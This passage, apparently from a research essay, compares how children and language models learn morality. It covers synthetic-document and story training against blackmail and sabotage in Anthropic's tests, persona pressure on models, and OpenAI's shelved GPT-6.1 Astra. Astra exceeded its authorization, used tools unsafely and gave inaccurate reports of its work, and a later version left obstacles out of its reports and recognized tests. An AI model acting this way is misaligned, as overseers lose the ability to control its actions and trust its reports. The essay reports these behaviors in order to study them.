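Kutasov and colleagues also tried to teach the constitution through synthetic document training, which continues pretraining on texts that a language model has written for the purpose. Claude lists about a hundred kinds of document, divides each into subtypes, such as a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress, and drafts documents for several thousand subtypes. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrites each draft using the constitution, and a scoring step removes documents that contradict the constitution. Some of the documents criticize it, as real commentary would.

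Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from conversations covering the same material. The researchers suspect this is because models acquire most of their facts from documents and learn from conversations mainly how to use those facts. If a model sees new facts only in an assistant's answers, it may learn that the assistant makes things up.

The stories have a narrator who describes what a character thinks and feels while deciding, which a factual document can't easily provide. About 12,000 of them, or 30 million tokens, showed an AI with good "mental health", such as one that sets boundaries and stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychology mattered or whether any stories about kind machines would have had the same effect.

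A collection of more than 300 million tokens cut the blackmail rate from over 60 percent to 25 percent, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. With more emphasis on positive stories, the rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, which is an average over three tests, because the document experiments measured only blackmail, in models with only a little chat training.

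The gains also lasted through later training. The researchers put four versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning aimed at making it less harmful. They had first trained three of the versions on the constitutional documents, and those three kept their advantage over the fourth. Kutasov and colleagues think the two kinds of training reinforce each other. Variety within reinforcement learning also helped. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat tasks slightly sped up progress on the tests, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks.

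Rewards that favor good conduct are a mild test of whether that conduct survives. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would protect a model from rewards that encourage cheating. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), working outside the company, report a less reassuring result in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked helpful AI with concern for animals. The documents presented animal welfare as something that competent institutions consider, without any instruction to care about it. The model scored 77 percent on a 26-question test, against 40 percent for a model trained on questions and answers, but the advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

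The comparison between formats is also uneven, because the first model learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from 0.19 million. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and say they are comparing whole training methods. The comparison therefore gives only limited support to the idea that training on documents works better.

### Reciting a constitution

A model might memorize the constitution without changing how it behaves. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared many experimental models on how well they recalled facts about the constitution, how well they answered open questions about values, and how often they blackmailed. Models with better recall also gave better answers and blackmailed less. The researchers conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing" the content.

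This is encouraging, but there is another possible explanation. The models were trained on different amounts of text, from small collections of documents to very large ones. More text could improve recall and conduct separately, and the scores would still rise together. A comparison of models trained on the same amount would be more convincing. The two don't always improve together, since reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving the answers to open questions, and the researchers can't explain why.

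Kutasov and colleagues also found that the models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". They take this as a sign that the model is not fully attached to the character of Claude. Better chat examples did not remove the difference, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5.

### How much the evidence can bear

Anthropic tested its own models on scenarios it wrote, using training data that its models produced and filtered, and it has an interest in showing that its safety training works. But the post reports failures as well as successes, including failures by a model the company had already released. Kutasov and colleagues also ran most experiments on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so those models can't have read about it. Work by Tice and colleagues, which used different models and did not use Claude's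 constitution, also supports the central claim that documents about good AI improve conduct.

The narrow range of the tests is a greater limitation. They cover blackmail, sabotage and framing, which are all dramatic temptations for an AI with a strong goal. Claude Opus 4.5 never gave in to them, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful conduct in situations they haven't tried. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such situations and found that later models from several companies, including Claude, still misbehaved in newly invented ones. None of the tests resembles the small, repeated choices that make up most of honest conduct.

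### The named character

A skeptic can accept all these figures and still say that the model has learned how a character called Claude talks. The effect of the name in the sabotage test fits this reading well, as does the difference between the model's statements about Claude's beliefs and its statements about its own.

Some of the results fit this view less well. In the blackmail test the model has to act, if only in a simulated office, and training on pure conversation changed how it acted. The first set of stories, which was about AI systems in general and was meant to change the model's expectations of characters other than Claude, also reduced misconduct. The training evidently taught something broader than a manner of speaking.

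Marks and colleagues describe two extreme pictures of what lies behind the Assistant character. In one, the language model is a creature with its own aims that wears the Assistant as a mask. In the other, the model is more like the engine that runs a simulation, and has no aims apart from those of the people simulated in it. If the engine picture is right, moral training only needs to give the Assistant good values, but if the mask picture is right, such training could improve the mask without changing the model's own aims. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, examines three popular training methods. It argues that whether each method aligns the model or just its mask depends on how much of the model's behavior its persona explains, but it offers no experiments.

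Researchers could test part of this dispute without settling what underlies the model's persona. They could give a model with the newer training other names and roles and see whether its old conduct returns. The published name experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, so it can't show whether the newer training on stories and documents has closed the gap between a model's conduct as Claude and its conduct under other names. If a model refuses to commit blackmail as Claude but does so under another name, it has something narrower than a moral disposition, even if the reasons it gives as Claude sound good.

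## How learning speed compares between children and machines

After further training on 3 million tokens of advice, Claude Sonnet 4 almost stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's tests. Some toddlers hear roughly that many words in a year, but the model had already been trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime. Whether it learned faster than a child depends on whether speed is measured in days, morally relevant experiences, words, or total work, including the work of building a simulation and checking the result.

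### By the clock

Machines can accumulate experience in far less calendar time than children. In 2018, OpenAI said that OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game *Dota 2*, played 180 years of games against itself every day. At that rate, eighteen years of play take less than two and a half hours. But this experience is split into about two million games a day, each lasting about 45 minutes, which is too short for an agent to keep a promise until the following week.

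OpenAI Five gathered about 66,000 days of experience per day, but its networks were far smaller than a brain. Cannell doubts that a brain-sized mind could run much faster than real time. If that is right, a hundred copies of one would together gather only about a hundred days of experience per day.

A language model's learning time depends on how quickly its hardware processes text. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that it processes 10,000 tokens a second. The 3 million tokens of advice then take five minutes, and the 85 million tokens in the largest set of examples that Anthropic tried on the same model take less than two and a half hours. Pretraining takes weeks or months, but a model could still finish it before a newborn learned to walk. A child takes about three years to start condemning hitting on her own account.

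### How often parents correct a child

Counting experiences is harder because someone has to decide what qualifies as one. The psychologist Martin Hoffman focused on what he called discipline encounters, in which a parent tries to change a child's behavior against the child's will. An encounter ends when the child complies, the parent gives up, or something interrupts them. In *From Discipline to Internalization*, Hoffman (2000) argues that guilt and the motive to avoid harming others originate in these encounters, especially those in which the child has hurt someone. He says the encounters are important partly because they are frequent. In his own study of preschoolers, an average encounter took two or three attempts, though one took 17.

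In Dahl's (2016) *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, observers filmed 26 American families at home for two and a half hours at a time, when the youngest child was 14, 19 and 24 months old. Over 72 visits, mothers intervened in what the child was doing 1,861 times, or 10.3 times an hour. Most interventions had little to do with morality. In 56 percent of cases the child was making a mess or causing some other inconvenience, and in 38 percent the child was in some danger. Only 120 interventions (6.4 percent), or one every hour and a half, involved the child hurting a parent, a sibling or a pet.

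If a toddler is awake for twelve hours a day and the rate stays the same throughout, her mother corrects her about 45,000 times a year, about 2,900 of them because she has hurt someone or is about to. At that rate, she would receive about 770,000 corrections between her first and eighteenth birthdays, about 50,000 of them for harm. The true totals could be much lower, since hitting and biting decline after the second year. The visits also included a mealtime and an older sibling, which may have led to more corrections than usual. On the other hand, the count leaves out corrections from fathers, teachers and other children.

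The choice of unit can change these figures considerably. For *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, Bailey watched 15 mothers with firstborn children just over a year old and recorded a command about every two minutes, three times Dahl's rate. But many commands aren't corrections, since a mother may just want the child to bring her a ball. A single incident in Dahl's study could also include from one to 27 actions by the mother.

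Some of the corrections carry more information than others. Mothers gave a reason in 41 percent of incidents. When the child had hurt somebody and the mother gave a reason, she mentioned the harm to the victim 63 percent of the time. If mothers explained harmful acts about as often as other misbehavior, a toddler would hear about twice a day that she had hurt someone or was about to.

Mothers were also firmer when children hurt others, relenting or compromising in 2.5 percent of these incidents, compared with 10.3 percent of those about inconvenience. Dahl found that the dangers to the child were on average physically more serious than the harms she did to others, so severity doesn't explain the mothers' firmness. A designer could copy this emphasis by penalizing an agent more for harming others than for spilling juice, but the agent would not learn from the penalty alone why the two differ.

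### How many lessons a machine needs

An agent could get through a childhood's worth of corrections in hours or days. If a written account of one correction takes 300 tokens, the 50,000 corrections for harm come to 15 million tokens. At 10,000 tokens a second, a model would read those in 25 minutes and all 770,000 corrections in about six and a half hours. An agent that has to act and wait for a response would take longer, but probably days at most if its partners are simulated.

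Measured by the number of examples, an agent that starts from nothing learns much more slowly than a child. Tennant and colleagues trained their simplest agents on 10,000 rounds of a single game, and not all of them had settled by the end. A toddler would need more than three years to receive that many corrections for hurting others. By her third birthday, when she is starting to make moral judgments of her own, she has had perhaps 6,000, along with a great deal of other experience.

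A pretrained language model can change its moral verdicts after relatively few examples. An and Du changed a model's verdicts with 119 dilemmas, about as many as the corrections a toddler receives for harm in two weeks, although the model went over them repeatedly. More examples don't always help. Anthropic's 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptation equal more than three years of such corrections, yet they reduced misconduct only modestly.

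### Why one example can teach a child so much

Children can't learn morality one case at a time, because they constantly meet new people and situations. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose that children infer the values behind the choices they see. In their model, each person gives a certain weight to the welfare of relatives, friends, strangers and so on. The learner watches what people do and works out which weights would make them act that way, rather than simply copying their actions.

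Suppose a girl isn't sure whether her father puts family before strangers, and thinks it equally likely that he does or doesn't. She then sees him lend his only umbrella to a drenched stranger instead of to his brother, who is merely damp. Suppose also that an impartial man would do this 80 percent of the time and a man who favored his family 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the probability that her father is impartial becomes:

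(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

After three similar choices, it is above 98 percent, and she can now predict how he will treat people neither of them has met. By comparison, an agent that learns by making small corrections to a table of values can need about 70 repetitions to get halfway to the right value for one move in one situation.

A child can work out someone else's values without sharing them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that learners change their own values by adopting those of people they care about and by adjusting their principles to fit their feelings about particular individuals. A man who dislikes foreigners but becomes fond of one may come to value the whole group more. A single friendship could therefore change a learner's values more than many corrections would, which is a good reason not to treat all morally relevant experiences as equal.

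Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' computer model describes how children could learn, but its success in simulation doesn't show that they learn this way. The model also gives the learner a head start by assuming that people come equipped to give some weight to the welfare of others, so the learner only has to find out how much weight and for whom. Even with that head start, real children don't balance these considerations as adults in their culture do until later in development.

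The model suggests that machines need not learn slowly from examples, since a program that already has the right categories can learn a lot from a few observations. Providing those categories for all of moral life is difficult because nobody has managed to write them all down. Pretraining may provide many of them, though much less efficiently.

### Words heard and words read

Researchers have much better estimates for language. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on roughly the amount of language a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, which the organizers rounded up to a limit of 100 million. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) also puts the total at under 100 million by age 13, and describes children as far more efficient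 than neural networks at learning language from limited data.

Developers typically train current large language models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). One trillion words is 10,000 times the BabyLM limit of 100 million. A child who hears 2 to 7 million words a year would need between 140,000 and 500,000 years to hear a trillion.

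The gap between children and models probably exaggerates how much text a model needs to learn morality, because much of its training text is about chemistry, football results or computer code. Words also mean more to a child, who hears a brother say "that hurts" and can see that he is crying and has been bitten. Text quality matters too. The organizers of the second challenge let competitors choose their own text, partly because better data had greatly improved larger models.

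The BabyLM competition's main benchmarks test grammar, so the results don't show how much morality a model could learn from 100 million words. Researchers could test this by looking for moral categories in BabyLM models, as Yu and colleagues did in much larger ones. If the models already represented care and fairness separately after 100 million words, the trillions of words used to train larger models would matter much less to the comparison with children.

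### Whether pretraining counts

The comparison between children and language models changes a great deal when pretraining counts as part of moral learning:

| Measure | Child | Model, later training only | Model, pretraining included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Years | Minutes or hours | Weeks or months |
| Words | Under 100 million by age 13 | About 2 million in the advice data | Trillions |
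| Moral lessons | About 2,900 corrections for harm a year as a toddler | 119 dilemmas in one experiment, 10,000 transcripts in another | Unknown, but presumably far more |

One reason to leave pretraining out of a machine's learning time is that children may also start with an inheritance. If nativists are right, evolution prepared them for moral learning, and we don't count the time that took as part of a child's learning. Pretraining might be the machine's equivalent. But every model built from scratch must go through pretraining, while a child does not go through evolution. Pretraining also exposes the model to most of the praise, blame and argument it later draws on. It therefore seems closer to upbringing than to evolution, though it resembles both.

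Whether to count pretraining seems to depend on the question being asked. It should count when estimating how quickly a developer could produce a decent agent from nothing, in which case the machine needs much less time than a child but vastly more language. If the question is how quickly an existing model's conduct could change, pretraining should be left out, and the machine needs less time and less language than a child. People who say that machines learn morality in minutes usually mean existing models, but they are easily misunderstood as describing a machine that starts from nothing.

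### The work around a training run

The length of a training run doesn't include the time spent preparing for it or checking the results. Before Hendrycks and colleagues could train agents on 25 text adventures, students spent six months marking the morally relevant events. Suppose a similar project takes 180 days to prepare, one day to train and 30 days to check. A computer a hundred times faster would shorten the project from 211 days to about 210.

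Checking an agent can take longer than training it, especially when the misconduct is rare. An agent that does something seriously wrong once in a thousand opportunities has about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand tests without a fault. Researchers need about 3,000 clean tests to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, assuming the tests are independent and resemble the situations the agent will meet. If a person takes two minutes to judge each test, that is 100 hours of work. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million clean tests and about fifty years of one person's working time. Another model could judge the tests much faster, but people would then have to check that model's judgments.

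Parents also put an enormous amount of work into raising a child, though it's hard to say how much of it is moral education, because they often teach while doing other things, such as stopping a fight while making breakfast. They have to start again with each child, while a developer can easily copy a finished agent. Preparation and checking may use up much of the time that fast training saves for a single agent, but if the developer makes a million copies, that work comes to very little per agent.

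### What a hundred copies could save

Copies can also shorten the upbringing itself. Cannell expects a hundred copies that share what they learn to learn almost a hundred times faster than one. The word "almost" could hide a large loss if some lessons have to wait for others. Let s be the share of the upbringing, measured by how long it takes one agent, that has to happen in a single unbroken order. Let N be the number of copies. If the copies can divide the remaining lessons evenly and combine what they learn without loss, then:

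speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs on several processors. When s is zero, a hundred copies learn a hundred times faster. When s is 0.2, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 100), or about 4.8. The table applies the formula to an upbringing that would take one agent eighteen years, using assumed rather than measured values of s.

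| Share that must come in order (s) | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 years | 66 days | 7 days |
| 0.05 | 2.6 years | 1.1 years | 11 months |
| 0.2 | 5.0 years | 3.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 9.9 years | 9.1 years | 9.0 years |

If a fifth of the upbringing must happen in strict order, going from a hundred copies to a thousand saves less than two months, and no number of copies could bring the total below 3.6 years. At that point, developers would gain more from making each agent run faster. Running agents at twice real time would halve every figure in the table, but only if their teachers could keep up.

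Agents could still learn quickly if they had to pass through stages in a fixed order, such as Kohlberg's. Suppose there were six stages of three years each. A hundred copies of an agent could divide the first stage's lessons among themselves, combine what they had learned after eleven days, and start the second stage together. They would finish all six stages in 66 days. The value of s is high only if individual lessons build on one another in a long chain, or if a single experience takes a long time.

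Friendship might be an experience of this kind. If an agent had to live through two years of one real friendship, s would be at least 2 ÷ 18, or about 0.11, and a hundred copies would need about 2.2 years.

The formula can also overstate the benefit of running many copies, since two of them might learn the same lesson, or learn things that conflict and so are hard to combine. Cannell suggests managing many simulated worlds at once, ending the unproductive ones, merging those that have become alike and branching off new ones from the best. This should reduce duplication, but abandoned worlds will still have used computing time, and somebody has to decide which worlds are productive.

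Researchers could estimate s for a particular kind of agent by giving the same curriculum to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies and recording how long each group takes to reach the same standard of conduct. If adding copies soon stopped reducing the time, either s would be high or the copies would be bad at sharing what they learned. Comparing how much each copy learned alone with how much of that remained after merging would help tell these explanations apart.

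### Giving children and machines the same lesson

A direct comparison would teach children and agents the same moral lesson, one new to both, and record how much teaching each needed. For instance, players in a simple game might earn points by moving imaginary creatures into the shade, which causes the creatures pain. A teacher would correct every player in the same way. The researchers would count the corrections, words and minutes each player needed before leaving the creatures in the light without a reminder, even though this meant earning fewer points.

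Researchers would also have to test for more than obedience to one rule. A later round could introduce a different creature that suffers from noise, without instructions hinting that anyone might get hurt. Researchers should test the players again a month later. A pause has no effect on a model, so to make the comparison fair, they would need to train it on unrelated tasks in the meantime, much as a child spends the month learning other things.

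Researchers should also vary the agents' pretraining. A four-year-old has heard between 8 and 28 million words, so one model could be trained on a similar number and another on the usual trillions. The first model might not understand the game well enough to play, and the researchers would then have to simplify it for everyone. If both models could play, the difference in how fast they learned would show how much pretraining contributes to speed. If the first model needed thousands of corrections and the second needed five, that would be strong evidence that most of the machines' speed comes from pretraining.

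## Whether quickly learned conduct holds in new situations

The number of corrections an agent needs measures how fast it learned to be good only if its good conduct holds in new situations. A boy who stops hitting his sister within a week, but only while their mother is in the room, has mostly learned to watch for his mother. Similarly, a machine whose good conduct disappears outside its training situations hasn't acquired a moral disposition, however quickly it was trained.

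Researchers can test for a disposition in three ways. They can put the agent in unfamiliar situations, where a memorized response no longer fits. They can have somebody press it to behave badly, since honesty has little value if it gives way at the first suggestion. And they can give it long tasks with real consequences, in which temptation comes in small steps and nobody points out which step raises a moral question. An agent can do well on familiar tests and still fail these. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on imitation tests, for example, the model's broader conduct did not improve.

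### From a game to a story

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained language models on a game and then tested them on stories, with and without pressure. The models were Google's Gemma, at 27 and 9 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama, at 8 billion. They played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as in Tennant and colleagues' experiment, for at most 200 episodes against a partner that copied their last move. Singh trained three versions of each model. One earned only the game's points, one earned points plus a reward for moral moves, and one earned points plus a reward for moral reasoning, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded from 0 to 4.

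The test had 30 short stories about matters such as corruption, loyalty and whistleblowing, each with four possible actions. In a typical dilemma, a poor family can't pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits. Each action had ratings for harm, deception and three other moral faults. A model's score was the average rating of the actions it chose, so lower scores are better. The table gives the results for the larger Gemma model.

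| Training | Score without pressure | Average rise under pressure | Score when told to play a named villain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.162 | 0.265 |
| Game points only | 0.046 | 0.153 | 0.275 |
| Points and moral moves | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.131 |
| Points and moral reasoning | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

Without pressure, moral training made little difference to how the models acted in the stories. The larger Gemma improved slightly, but it already behaved well and had little room to improve. The smaller Gemma's score rose from 0.050 to about 0.07, which is slightly worse. The test used only 30 stories, so neither change is strong evidence that training had an effect.

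After training, the larger model's accuracy on 200 yes-or-no questions about right and wrong fell from 78 to 66.5 percent. Singh checked that garbled answers hadn't caused the drop, so the model had changed its verdicts. Something it learned in the game had carried over to unfamiliar questions without improving its moral judgment.

### Under pressure from a persona

Singh then told the models to adopt personas that put something else ahead of morality. Some of the instructions included an argument or a claim to expertise, one was a blunt order, and one used a ruthless character from popular fiction. Singh put them in the system message, where developers normally define a model's role, so the pressure was about as strong as this method allows.

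Moral training made the Gemma models much less susceptible to pressure. Under pressure, the larger Gemma's score rose by about 0.16 without moral training but by only about 0.03 with it. After either kind of moral training, four of the five personas had almost no effect on the smaller Gemma. The results for Llama were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Singh's follow-up used the larger Gemma, 205 stories and five training runs, with personas in a quarter of the training episodes. The average rise in score was 0.175 for the untrained model and 0.030 for the model rewarded for moral reasoning. For a model trained with the same personas but given random rewards, the rise was 0.168, so practice with the personas evidently had little effect by itself. It may not have added much to moral training either, since the model in the first experiment did about as well without it, although the two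 experiments used different stories.

The two morally trained models in the follow-up stopped training after only 95 episodes, which is fast, but it is unclear what they learned. The larger Gemma cooperated in more than 95 percent of rounds before any training, so there was almost nothing to correct, and the reward for moral moves applied in only 10 of 3,040 training samples. Yet that model's score rose by just 0.045 under pressure. Singh suggests that rare but consistent rewards can still steer training, but concedes that any rare reward, moral or not, might have had the same effect, which nobody has tested.

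The reward for reasoning gave the model feedback on every sample, so its effect is more credible, but Singh did not check Claude's grades against human moral judgments. The model may have learned Claude's moral views, or a style of argument that Claude grades highly. This concern applies more to the training than to the test, because a single research group, not Claude, rated the actions in the stories. That group did not measure how well its members agreed.

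The named villain was the exception to the good results. In the smaller Gemma, moral training gave no protection against this persona. The trained versions scored 0.264 and 0.288, compared with 0.246 for the untrained model. In the larger model, moral training removed about half of the persona's effect. An unnamed fictional villain had hardly any effect on the larger model after moral training, so fiction alone isn't the problem. Singh thinks a named character gives the model a stronger identity to maintain. This fits Marks and colleagues' idea that models learn ready-made characters in pretraining, since the pretraining text presumably includes enough about a famous villain for a model to play him in detail.

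A model that picks the villain's options may simply be playing the role it was given, as a novelist would want it to. But if the same model can send emails or move money, the fact that it is playing a role doesn't lessen the harm to its victims. The test can't show whether a model in character would stop when the consequences became real.

Safety instructions were a poor substitute for training. Placing one before the persona lowered the larger Gemma's villain scores by only 1 to 14 percent, and in the smaller models such instructions made the results worse in most conditions.

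Singh also transferred some of the resistance much faster, without training, by adding one direction from the trained model's internal activity to the untrained model's, much as Yu and colleagues steered answers to questionnaires. This gave the untrained model 83 percent of the average protection, but only 29 percent against the named villain. A trait this easy to copy is probably closer to a general resistance to pressure than to a developed moral character. That resistance is useful, and people need it too, but an agent could have it and still overlook its own unkind acts when nobody had pressured it into them.

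### One choice or many

Moral conduct can also change when a single choice becomes a series. In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) adapted a 2012 laboratory experiment in which the more money participants gave up, the weaker the electric shocks another person received. They gave a text version, with no real money or shocks, to 11 models, most of them a year or more old.

In some versions of the task, the model was given a description of the situation and asked once what it would do. In others, it was asked repeatedly how much it would spend on the next trial.

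| Version of the task | Average amount kept |
|---|---|
| One choice, short description | £0.36 |
| One choice, fuller description | £0.55 |
| Repeated choices | £7.28 |
| Repeated choices with more realistic detail | £7.31 |
| The same, with a description of how the victim's hand moved | £4.86 |

Ten of the 11 models kept nothing when they chose only once. When they chose repeatedly, nine of the 11 kept more than they had with the short description. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from keeping nothing to keeping £8.14, and to exactly £10 when the task included more realistic detail. Two of the Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave up all the money in every version, so this kind of instability, though common, is not inevitable.

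Part of the change may come from the wording. "What would you choose to do?" invites a statement of principle, while a request for an amount invites a number, perhaps a moderate one. One of the smaller Qwen models kept exactly £10 every time in two of the versions, which looks more like a habit of answering than a judgment about pain. Either way, a single answer from each model would have been a very poor guide to what it did next.

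Describing the victim's hand lowered the average amount kept, but the effect varied between models. The Qwen model that had kept £10 now kept £1.38, while one Llama model kept slightly more than before. Only four models showed a clear drop, so most of these models did not reliably respond to signs of pain described in text.

People in the original experiment also kept more when they chose repeatedly. But they kept more as the situation became more real, whereas the models kept least when they could read about the victim's reaction. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models were responding to words associated with harm. The comparison needs some caution because the human figures come from a different experiment with real shocks, and because the paper's introduction reports that real feedback made people keep less.

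In TPvG, Zhang and colleagues tested existing models without giving them moral training, but their work bears on how to judge such training. An and Du, for example, asked their models for one verdict per dilemma, and good results in that format may not predict conduct over a series of choices.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The best recent evidence about long tasks comes from OpenAI, which designed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to carry out complex work with little human help. The company planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain said it also fell short in how it told users what it had done.

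GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave some inaccurate accounts of its own work. Yet Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. These results may be connected, since rewarding an assistant for finishing tasks could lead it to treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

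Weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported progress on the same problem. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct. OpenAI credited changes that ranged from the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. Those changes did not guarantee equally good conduct in the next version.

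Even GPT-6 Astra's results depend on the test. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. This needn't contradict OpenAI's result, since a more capable model may attempt attacks that a weaker one couldn't. But orderly conduct in coding tasks doesn't show that the model would respect limits everywhere.

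OpenAI's later models show mixed results. The company told users that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, is more likely than the previous Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about its limitations (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). OpenAI released a new Astra, GPT-6.2, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). OpenAI found that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), which is a serious fault for anyone relying on the report.

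The public evidence doesn't support calling the shelved release a failure of fast moral training. OpenAI has not said how often the model broke its limits or which part of training was responsible, and it still planned to investigate the cause when it shelved the release. Staying within scope is also only part of morality, since a clerk can do that all day while helping a fraudster. Telling people truthfully what one has done is much closer to the honesty discussed in the first section, where somebody is tempted to invent a figure for a late report. The case does show that a model can get better at its work while getting worse at this kind of honesty, so developers have to test each version afresh.

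Testing becomes harder if models can tell when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI accepts that this limits what its tests can show about generalization. For the same reason, Cannell wanted his simulated agents never to suspect a test, but an agent working in an ordinary office can hardly be kept that unaware.

### How consistent people are

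People would not do especially well on these tests either. In a classic study from the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May examined whether children who told the truth at home also told it at school, and found only very weak correlations. Watts (2024) reports this result in *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue* and concludes that truthfulness, at least in children, does not seem to be a virtue that holds across situations.

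A parent could predict little from a weak correlation between honesty at home and honesty at school. If the correlation were 0.2 and scores followed a bell curve, a child of above-average honesty at home would have about a 56 percent chance of being above average at school, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation.

A weak correlation between single tests can still hide a real tendency, because one occasion is a poor sample of anybody's conduct. A standard formula gives the correlation between two averages, each taken over k comparable tests, when single tests correlate at r:

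correlation between averages = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between single tests (r) is 0.2, the correlation between the averages of two sets of 20 tests is 0.83. A child's honesty could therefore be hard to predict on a given day but fairly predictable over a school year. This holds only if the lapses are scattered across settings. If a boy reliably tells the truth at home and reliably lies at school, no amount of evidence from home will reveal that he lies at school. Likewise, if a model behaves well in stories and badly with tools, no number of tests using stories will reveal the bad behavior.

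Adults are inconsistent too. Watts describes research on bystanders who failed to help someone in trouble, though many of them believed they were the kind of person who would. Watts also notes that people can feel terrible guilt about something and keep doing it. Exceptionally virtuous people may be more consistent, but few of us would meet their standard.

One might object that machines are held to an unfair standard. Critics say that a model never had a moral disposition if it refuses a bribe in one story and accepts it in another, but they wouldn't say this of a ten-year-old who is honest with his mother and cheats on a spelling test. Since people are also only partly consistent across situations, it seems better to treat a disposition as a matter of degree and to judge people and models on the same scale.

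That leaves open how consistent a machine should be before we trust it with a job. Watts raises the possibility that computers could be consistently virtuous where humans normally fail, and if so, there would be little reason to settle for human-level consistency. Human lapses are also easier to anticipate than a machine's. Watts suggests that whether people tell the truth may depend partly on how important it seems and partly on what they can get away with, and most of us learn to be careful in such cases. Few people would guess that repeatedly asking a model for an amount could turn it from generous to selfish.

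### One fault in every copy

A stronger reason to ask more of machines is that every copy of a model has the same faults. Suppose an awkward request would lead one bookkeeper in 20 to falsify a figure. If a thousand firms with their own bookkeepers receive it, about 50 will end up with false accounts. If the firms all use the same model instead, and the request works on it, nearly all of them will have false accounts. The request might not work on the model at all, so the average damage could be the same, but the worst case is about 20 times as bad. Anyone who discovers a request that works can also use it on every other firm with that model.

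Colleagues often catch one another's mistakes because they have different weaknesses. If a second copy of the same model reviews the first copy's accounts, it may well miss the same mistakes. Firms could use a different company's model as the reviewer, although models trained on much the same human writing may share some weaknesses.

Testing one copy of a model gives evidence about every copy, whereas testing one child reveals very little about the next. A developer who finds a fault can also correct it in every copy at once. These advantages make very thorough testing practical and are a good reason to require it. Testing helps least with rare faults, which people checking by hand would probably miss. A model that handled ten million tasks daily would commit a one-in-a-million fault about ten times a day.

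## How quickly a trained model's values have been changed

Further training can correct a model's faults only if it can still change the model's values. Researchers have measured how many examples this takes, and have found that values can change quickly even when nobody intends it.

### When a model's opinions settle

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions throughout post-training instead of testing only the finished model. They collected 550 questions on eleven disputed subjects, such as whether to stop immigration, and had each model answer every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supporting, neutral or opposing. The researchers averaged these probabilities for each subject and called the result the model's "value" on it. Two of them checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 92 percent. Bhatia and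 colleagues call any change in these averages "value drift", though the term often means a change in an agent's values that nobody chose. The averages measure what a model says about immigration, for example, which may differ from how it would treat an immigrant.

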